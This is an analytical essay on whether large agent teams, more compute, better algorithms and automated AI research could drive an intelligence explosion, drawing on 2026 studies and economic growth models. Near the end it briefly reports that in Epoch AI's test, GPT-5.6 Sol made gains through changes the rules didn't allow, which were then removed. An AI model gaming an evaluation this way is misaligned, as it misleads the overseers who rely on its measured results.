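In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. If all the agents worked the whole time, that is about 880,000 hours, or a century of work for one agent.

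The proof shows that a very large team can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but not that the problem needed 10,000 agents. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the run several times each with teams of, say, 100, 1,000 and 9,000 agents that had not seen the solution.

Suppose the agents worked independently and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the proof. A thousand agents would have succeeded 39% of the time, 9,000 agents 98.9% and 10,000 agents 99.3%, so the last thousand would have added less than half a percentage point. If each agent's chance was 1 in 20,000, then 9,000 agents would have succeeded 36% of the time and 10,000 agents 39%, so the last thousand would have added three points. A single success is consistent with both cases. It is also consistent with the agents having depended on one another's results, so that a team half the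 size would have failed, or with a smaller team being able to finish sooner.

VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the run had benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, the company's programming tool. If an important idea came from that data, the proof is weaker evidence of what the agents could discover on their own. Either way, the lack of a comparison with smaller teams would be a problem.

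### Speed or harder problems

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam says he thinks people expect too much of large teams of agents. He separates speed from intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He argues that more agents can solve many problems sooner, but that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds much better ways to divide such problems among them.

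*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams of agents working on a task modeled as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on. Each team is scored separately by the share of steps it finishes and by the value of the best one. If a task has ten chains of ten one-hour steps, one agent needs 100 hours to finish everything and ten agents need 10. But if the valuable result lies at the end of one known chain, a single agent can reach it in 10 hours, as fast as ten agents. If nobody knows which chain it is, a single agent needs 55 hours on average, while ten agents still need only 10.

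The clearest evidence against Naam's position is LP85, a game that a team of five agents often solved but single agents never did. The packing and digit-recognition results are also evidence against it. But all of these results come from very small teams with reliable feedback, so they don't show whether adding a thousandth agent would also make harder problems solvable.

Naam extends his curves to a billion agents and counts the gain from the first tenfold increase as one unit. The next table does the same for three invented curves.

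| Agents | Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | Each tenfold increase adds the same | Output grows with the square root of the number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.0 | 9 | about 14,600 |

The curves differ by less than a factor of three at 100 agents, but by a factor of more than 7,000 at a billion. Measurement errors or a different choice of test could easily hide the smaller difference, so the experiments with five, nine or 128 agents can't support a confident forecast for a billion in either direction. Naam partly accepts this, saying that there is less experimental evidence than he would like and that he expects to revise his conclusion as more arrives.

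Groups can also change abruptly as they grow. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Larger groups became more certain to settle on one particular word, sometimes one their members disliked. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Agreeing on a word is different from solving a problem, but the result suggests that patterns found in small groups may not continue smoothly in larger ones.

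Toby Ord reached a more moderate estimate a few weeks before Naam's essay. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord calculates that using ten times as many agents helps about as much as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent for the same result. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Like Naam, Ord concludes that the main reason to use a large team is speed. But he had hoped for lower returns, because they would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

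If Ord's estimate held up to 10,000 agents, using that many would be equivalent to giving one agent 81 to 625 times as many tokens. The 88 hours that OpenAI's team spent on Navier–Stokes would correspond to ten months to six years of work by a single agent. That is a poor return on 10,000 times the compute, but few people would wait six years, and a single agent might drift off task long before then. For long jobs, the extra speed can therefore determine whether a problem gets solved at all.

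The returns could also change as developers improve the agents. Most of today's teams follow roles that a programmer has written, but Epoch AI expects that models trained from the start to create and coordinate their own helpers will replace these teams. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise thinks the returns may rise as developers learn to make agents work together.

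## Whether hardware alone is enough

Training agents to work together would be an improvement in methods, and better methods can make AI more capable without any extra compute. How far hardware could go without such improvements depends on which of three claims is meant:

- Hardware is necessary. Without more compute, better methods would not get very far.
- Hardware is sufficient with today's methods. A developer could keep the current training recipe, add enough compute and get much greater intelligence.
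- Hardware is sufficient with any method. Enough compute would produce much greater intelligence however the developer used it.

The claim about any method is false. A program that predicts each word from only the two words before it can't use anything earlier in the text, so once it has counted enough examples, more compute doesn't improve its predictions. The other two claims are harder to judge because developers have nearly always improved hardware and methods at the same time.

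### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, measured relative to a starting year. Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^25 operations and another the next year with 4 × 10^25. Between the two runs, its researchers find methods that need only a sixth of the compute for the same result. The second run has 4 × 6 = 24 times the effective compute of the first, so matching it with the old methods would take 2.4 × 10^26 operations.

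Under Chinchilla's published constants, the extra hardware alone would cut the reducible loss by 19%, while hardware and methods together would cut it by 39%. If both kept improving at these rates, halving the reducible loss would take about 17 months, compared with about 39 months if only hardware improved.

These rates are close to published estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and cites a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency for recent models. Its combined estimate uses a more cautious threefold gain, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

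### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognises objects in photographs. By 2019, developers could match that accuracy with a 44th of the original compute. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

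Language models are harder to compare because old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It gives each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, chosen to best fit 1,324 actual scores. On this scale, a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Researchers can then pick a level of capability and track how much compute is needed to reach it each year. The sixfold estimate comes from this work.

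MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher figure. It counts improvements in later training as well as pretraining, and tracks only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

| Estimate | Performance to match | Years covered | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
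| An earlier study led by Ho | Loss of language models | 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on many tests | up to 2025 | about 6 times |
| MIRI | Abilities that earlier models already had | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The disagreement matters because the gains compound. After five years, a threefold yearly gain makes methods 243 times as efficient, a sixfold gain 7,776 times and a sixtyfold gain almost 800 million times. Even a single estimate can be very uncertain. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better algorithms cut the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed level of ability by a factor of 3.2 a year, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1.5 to 6.8.

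The rate of catching up measures how quickly developers learn to match existing abilities with less compute, so a fast rate also doesn't mean that new abilities arrive equally fast.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The best recent evidence that methods matter is the disclosure, mentioned earlier, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that the largest training runs had probably already passed that level. So some models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 used less compute than the largest runs of the year before.

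According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more compute for its largest models, Mythos and Fable. If it did, compute may still have been essential to the strongest models.

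A small training run can also depend on a lot of other computing. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a model and 9 × 10^26 on the experiments behind it. If the company doubles its experiments the next year and repeats a training run of the same size with better methods, the improvement will look purely algorithmic, even though the company used almost twice as much compute in total.

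### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Researchers can rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. They estimate how much of an improvement the growth in compute explains, then attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can mislead. The usual model is

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. An extreme alternative is that capability equals whichever of A and T is smaller, so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

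Suppose the alternative is true, and A and T both rise from 10 to 40, so capability does too. A researcher who uses the first formula divides capability by compute, gets 1 in both years and finds no algorithmic progress. But if either algorithms or compute had stayed at 10, capability would have stayed there too, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

Real algorithms are less extreme, but some help more at larger scale. The next table compares two invented recipes that are equally good at 1 unit of compute. The reducible loss is C^(−0.07) with the old recipe and C^(−0.09) with the new one, where C is compute.

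| Compute | Loss with the old recipe | Loss with the new recipe | Compute saved by matching the old result with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 4.6 times less |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 22 times less |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 100 times less |

The new recipe stays the same between the second row and the last, but its measured advantage grows from 4.6 to 100. A study that compared the two recipes every few years, as budgets grew, would report steady algorithmic progress.

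Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of the measured progress in language models came about in this way. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate by Ho's team that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the change from older networks to transformers, although multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7.

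The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. To reach one level of loss, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers. To reach a lower level, they needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and added estimates for methods they had not tested:

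- Replacing LSTMs with transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Following Chinchilla's advice on model size and training text instead of Kaplan's saved a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else saved a factor of about 2.6.

Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the same decade of research may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

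This leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and the earlier estimate. Better training data may explain part of the gap, since the team ran no experiments on data and left it out of the total. Patel and Han think data has mattered more than model design. The largest model in the experiments also had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 depends on extending a line very far, and a small error in its slope would change the result a lot. The finding that the advantage of transformers grows with compute is better supported than any of the totals.

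Finding new methods takes compute too, because researchers have to test their ideas, but that compute is useless without a good idea to test (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). The experiments do not always have to be large. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, notes that AlexNet used two graphics chips and the original transformer paper used at most 64. But a small test can underestimate a method whose benefits grow with scale, and it may lead researchers to reject one that does harm at small scale but helps at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence on how far a shortage of compute holds back research "shaky".

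Methods may also depend less on scale than past progress implies, because developers with growing budgets had good reason to look for methods that worked well on large clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that if compute stopped growing, researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

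### Whether software could improve on fixed hardware

Scale-dependent methods are a problem for the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms while the stock of chips hardly grows. Whether this could happen depends partly on what Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research resources. In the models he discusses, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and gradually dies out if r is below 1.

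If developers discovered a method when training runs were small and measured its benefit after runs had grown a thousandfold, the measured efficiency gain would be too high for fixed hardware, where nobody could scale up the method after discovering it. The true value of r would then be lower, perhaps below 1.

Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each new set of methods with last year's rather than with those of a decade ago. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 operations. Matching that model with the 2025 methods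 would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so on fixed hardware the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient.

In terms of growth rates, going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. That would change the forecast only if the original estimate of r was between 1 and about 1.3. Davidson concludes that scale-dependent methods weaken the case only slightly, which is reasonable if companies measure progress over short periods, but he is guessing that they do. He asks them to publish the figures for scaled-down models, which would settle the matter. The correction would be much larger for an estimate based on old methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same decade of research gives a 3,360-fold gain at one compute budget and a 20-fold gain at another.

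### Swapping the recipe and the cluster

Two thought experiments show what hardware and methods can each do alone. In the first, an old training recipe runs on a modern cluster. In the table of invented recipes, raising compute from a thousand units to a billion cuts the old recipe's loss from 0.62 to 0.23, so hardware alone brings a large improvement even with a poor method.

Adding hardware alone is also a very wasteful way to increase intelligence. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, a 2012 LSTM recipe needs 1.3 × 10^22 operations to match the result of a 2023 recipe that uses about 4 × 10^18. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum rate would need about a year for the old recipe and less than three hours for the new one. In practice the old recipe would be even slower, because an LSTM has to finish each token before it starts the next, which would leave much of a large cluster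 idle.

In the table, switching to the modern recipe on an old cluster of a thousand units lowers the loss from 0.62 to 0.54, far less than changing only the hardware does. The real estimates show the same pattern. At 10^16 operations, a modern recipe does about as well as the old one would with 20 times the compute, while the compute used for language models grew by a factor of about ten million between 2012 and 2023. If developers had improved their methods but kept their old computers, they would probably have missed most of that decade's progress.

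Hardware was therefore necessary for reaching new levels of ability, but the compute needed to repeat an achievement keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if this continues, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and governments could no longer control such training by monitoring large clusters.

### Scale or new ideas

The computer scientist Richard Sutton is often quoted in support of scale. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computers get faster, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

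Sutton's essay recommends pursuing new ideas that gain more from each increase in compute. The transformer won because it gains more from added compute than the LSTM, which is also a general learning method but wastes nearly all of a modern cluster. The first thought experiment supports Sutton's advice.

Lu takes a position between the two camps. He argues that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency. He separates the amount of computation a scaling law requires from the time and electricity needed to perform it. Better chips, lower-precision numbers, sparse models and better software all reduce the time and electricity, so developers can keep moving along the same curve without the cost rising as quickly as the compute.

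In the second thought experiment, running a modern recipe on an old cluster brings a single gain, and progress then stops until somebody finds another. If efficiency rose sixfold every year on fixed hardware, halving the reducible loss under Chinchilla's published constants would take about two and a half years. If it rose threefold, halving the loss would take about four. But part of the measured efficiency gain came from growing budgets, so on fixed hardware efficiency would probably rise more slowly and halving the loss would take longer. Calling efficiency gains "required" is also a little too strong, since companies can pay for more compute without them for as long as their investors allow it.

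Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere's research lab, argues for a return to research in her 2025 essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". She thinks the relationship between training compute and performance has become unreliable, and points out that small recent models often beat much larger old ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with 22 times as many parameters. Falcon took only about five times as many operations to train, because Llama-3 8B was trained on over four times as much text. Still, the older recipe did worse despite using more compute, and Anthropic's disclosure is another such case.

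Sutskever made a similar case in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was now returning to an age of research, but with big computers. Most of the gains Anthropic reported a year later fit this description. OpenAI's faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026 also fits if new methods caused it, but not if OpenAI just used more chips.

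Sutskever accepted that a hundred times the compute would make a difference with today's methods, but he doubted that it would transform everything, because today's models generalise much worse than people do. By Chinchilla's law, a hundredfold increase would slightly more than halve the reducible loss. If errors were independent, that would roughly double the length of the tasks a model could complete. But a scaling law describes loss on text similar to the training text, so we can't use it to predict whether a much larger model would learn a new skill from as few examples as a person needs. To find out, a developer would have to keep its training methods fixed while increasing compute a hundredfold, and no company has a commercial reason to stop improving its methods for that long.

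## Whether many AI researchers would speed up progress

Better methods come from research, and AI companies want their models to take over that work. A company could then run thousands or millions of AI researchers at once. If they found more efficient algorithms, the same chips could run even more researchers. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that their definitions differ widely, which causes confusion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing most of it.

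### The standard growth model

Economists usually model research with a formula like this:

growth rate of A = S^m × A^(−b)

- A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI algorithms.
- S is research effort.
- m is parallelisability. Doubling the effort makes progress 2^m times as fast, which is 1.5 times if m is 0.6 and 1.2 times if m is 0.3.
- b is how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

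Suppose S doubles whenever A does, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then A^(m−b), so growth accelerates if m is greater than b and slows down if m is smaller. With b at 0.4 and m at 0.6, the growth rate is A^0.2, which rises by 15% each time A doubles. With m at 0.3, it is A^(−0.1), which falls by 7% each time. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

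| Doubling of A | Months if m = 0.6 | Months if m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 15.8 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 22.4 |
| 20th | 0.9 | 44.8 |

The times in the middle column would add up to less than eight years even if the table went on forever. Nothing can double infinitely often in eight years, so the formula must eventually stop applying.

AI researchers could speed up progress greatly even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating. Progress in the right-hand column slows down but never stops, and it could start with a large jump. If AI suddenly multiplied a company's research effort by 100, progress would become about four times as fast even with m at 0.3, since 100^0.3 is about 4. The next doubling would take three months instead of 12. Doublings would then slow down, taking 12 months again after about ten and a half years, by which time the algorithms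 would be a million times as efficient.

### How fast ideas get harder

The best-known evidence on b comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). They compared the growth of technology in several fields with the growth of research effort, and found that each unit of effort produced less and less progress. The eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity mentioned earlier is one of their results.

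That figure doesn't show that b is greater than m, though people often cite it against an intelligence explosion. Chips doubled in power every two years between 1971 and 2014, making them roughly 3 million times as powerful, while research effort grew 18-fold. For the growth rate to stay constant, 18^m has to equal 3,000,000^b, which makes m about five times b. If chips could have done the research themselves, the loop would easily have been strong enough to accelerate. But for the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years while technology advanced much more slowly than chips did, so the same calculation makes b about three times m.

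This method gives no clear answer for AI yet. Suppose research effort has grown fourfold a year, as training compute has. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, m is about 0.8 times b and the loop slows down. If they became six times as efficient, m is about 1.3 times b and the loop accelerates. Published estimates include both rates.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

The formula also assumes that m stays the same however many researchers there are. With m at 0.3, it implies that 10 billion times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast.

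The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. A second copy of a research paper adds nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles output, so extra researchers help only if someone can give them different work and combine the results. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

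In Trammell's model, effective research equals raw research effort or "parallelization technology", whichever is smaller. Parallelization technology means the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and putting it back together. Examples include a simulator that lets many engineers test changes to a factory at once and software for running teams of AI agents.

What happens then depends on how fast this technology improves. The numbers below come from the growth formula with m = 0.6 and b = 0.4, under the assumption that research effort has already reached the ceiling and doubles each time A doubles.

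- The ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort. The standard result still holds, and each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the last.
- The ceiling rises more slowly than research effort, but still fast enough for growth to accelerate. If it rises 1.78-fold with each doubling of A, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, which here means 1.59-fold. Every doubling takes the same time. AI may have raised the growth rate, but the rate no longer increases.

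Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to organise them. That could change if the number of researchers grew extremely fast.

AI workers should also raise the ceiling when they first take over, because copies are easier to train and coordinate than people. Trammell expects this gain to be large but to happen only once. Suppose it leaves the ceiling 100 times higher than current research effort, and the ceiling then rises as in the third case. Effort would reach the ceiling only after about 20 doublings of A, when algorithms would be about a million times as efficient as now. If the ceiling started only ten times higher, they would be about a thousand times as efficient by that point. Even in the least favourable of the three cases, a limit on parallel work could therefore take effect too late to prevent most of what people fear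 or hope for.

Trammell says that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion. He criticizes forecasters for trying to predict it from historical growth rates alone, and says almost nobody has studied how fast the ceiling rises.

### Why research can't all happen at once

According to Trammell, AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. One is that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, as in Amdahl's law, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner.

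A company can get around this a little by running follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need. Suppose finding a new training method takes 12 rounds of experiments. Each round lasts two weeks and has three possible outcomes, which determine what to try next. Running one round after another takes 24 weeks. With more chips, the company could run the first round and, at the same time, a follow-up for each of its three possible outcomes. That covers two rounds in two weeks, but takes 4 experiments instead of 2. Covering three rounds takes 13 experiments, and covering all 12 takes 265,720. Trammell gives an extreme version, in which a company skips research and tests every possible model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be far too many models to store.

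The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Copies of today's models are bad at coming up with different plans because they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, since neural networks are much easier to modify than brains. Each AI researcher might also get better at judging which experiments are worth running, which would speed up progress without adding researchers.

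Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. But a larger group that gets further in the same time also runs into harder problems, so the comparison would not separate m from b. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same target would avoid this. If ten times as many agents reached it in half the time, m would be about 0.3, and if they reached it in a quarter of the time, m would be about 0.6. The experiments with agent teams described earlier can't provide a value of m for AI research because they were too small and mostly tested other kinds of work.

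### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics often focus on limits to hardware. If the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't, each researcher can run fewer experiments. AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power.

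Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In the usual formula,

effective research = (g × K^q + (1−g) × L^q)^(1/q), with q = (σ−1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and g sets how much each matters. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^g × L^(1−g). In the table, K stays at 1, g is 0.5, and only L increases.

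| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If σ is 0.5, a million times as much thinking only doubles effective research. Whenever σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on how much extra thinking alone can increase research, and the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever m is greater than b, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1 and g is 0.5, only half of m counts, so an m of 0.6 acts like 0.3, which is too low for the loop to accelerate if b is 0.4.

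Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose during those years while compute got much cheaper. For every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and thinking can easily replace each other.

They got the opposite result when they counted experiments near the size of the companies' largest models instead of raw compute. Suppose the price of an operation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment that grows along with the largest run then costs five times as much, even though one of a fixed size costs half as much. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on these larger experiments although their cost rose faster than wages, which suggests that thinking could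 not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking brings no progress without more experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate isn't very stable either, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though too close to it to be sure that the true value is also below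 1.

One reply to the pessimistic version is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. If a test a thousandth of the full size is good enough, the chips needed for one full-size experiment can run a thousand tests. Whitfill and Wu accept this but point out that a fixed saving only raises the ceiling. Removing it would require AI researchers to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, which is harder for methods whose benefits depend on scale.

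Another reply is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments with the same compute. If it needs only a tenth of the compute to train a model as good as last year's, it can run ten times as many experiments on models of that quality. Whitfill and Wu answer that the same algorithms also improve the company's best models, so it can't run more experiments at the frontier than before. Who is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from models that are no longer the best.

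*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately leaves out this limit, compute for experiments, and models only how AI replaces human thinking. It separates efficiency gains, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, from capability gains, which reduce the share of research tasks that only humans can do. In its model, the tasks all depend on one another, so a company with ten times as many copies of an AI that can't choose good research questions would still have to wait for people to choose them.

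*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests, and Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials. A company could, for example, give some of its research teams twice as much compute and others twice as many AI agents, then compare the results after six months.

### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures so far on how the company's researchers use AI. It reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of the research staff used over $600 worth of AI agents a day, at customer prices. For every day of human work, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025, although OpenAI also had far more compute than in 2025.

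People still did much of the difficult work. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects progress to rise by less than these measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

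Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Roughly, a loop sustains itself if each gain leads to another of the same size. At a fifth of that strength, a 10% improvement would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and the total improvement would level off at 12.5%.

In his later essay on agent teams, Naam points out that the average OpenAI researcher was using 124 times as many tokens as before but running only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens measured research effort, these figures would mean that doubling the effort adds only 7% to the number of experiments.

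But the growth in tokens greatly overstates the growth in effort, because agents were doing so little to begin with. If agents' working time grew in proportion to their tokens and reached the 3.1 days per human workday that OpenAI reported, it must have started at about 0.025 days. With the human's own day included, total effort rose only fourfold, from 1.025 to 4.1 days, while tokens rose 124-fold. A fourfold rise in effort and a 1.6-fold rise in experiments correspond to an m of about 0.34. This estimate is rough because it treats an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's and ignores the extra compute, which probably accounts for some of the additional experiments. It also measures only the number of experiments, and agents may have helped researchers choose better ones.

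Naam calls his overall estimate tentative, since forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. His chart draws on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, one part of the loop's strength is the effect of algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research, so errors in the two estimates multiply. If each effect were actually 2.5 times its estimate, that part of the loop would be about six times as strong, which could close much or all of the gap Naam found.

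### Whether the acceleration has begun

Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but evidence published since then makes that harder to maintain. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a November METR report on Anthropic, which found that progress there had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if Anthropic's progress went from 10 points a year to 20 on some scale, AI would be responsible for 8 of the extra 10.

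That guess relies on Anthropic's private data and its own capability index, so outsiders can't check it. OpenAI's scores had also begun rising faster in 2024, before agents were good enough to have caused this. In an earlier note on measuring automated research, METR (2026) warns that companies tend to report AI's successes, and that capability scores show an acceleration only after the improved model exists. Even if the 80% figure is right, a pace that has doubled once will not necessarily double again.

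Smith also summarises a post by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But the history of chips shows that ideas can get much harder to find without b becoming greater than m.

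Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and that this will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. In the passages Smith quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that in both subjects people can check the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice.

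The comparison is useful but limited, because checking an answer usually takes much more time and compute in AI research. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a company often has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Researchers who think ten times as fast would still have to wait just as long for the training to finish.

### A direct test of AI researchers

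In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery that human researchers had already made (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and instructions to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced the method.

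On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and removed gains from changes the rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

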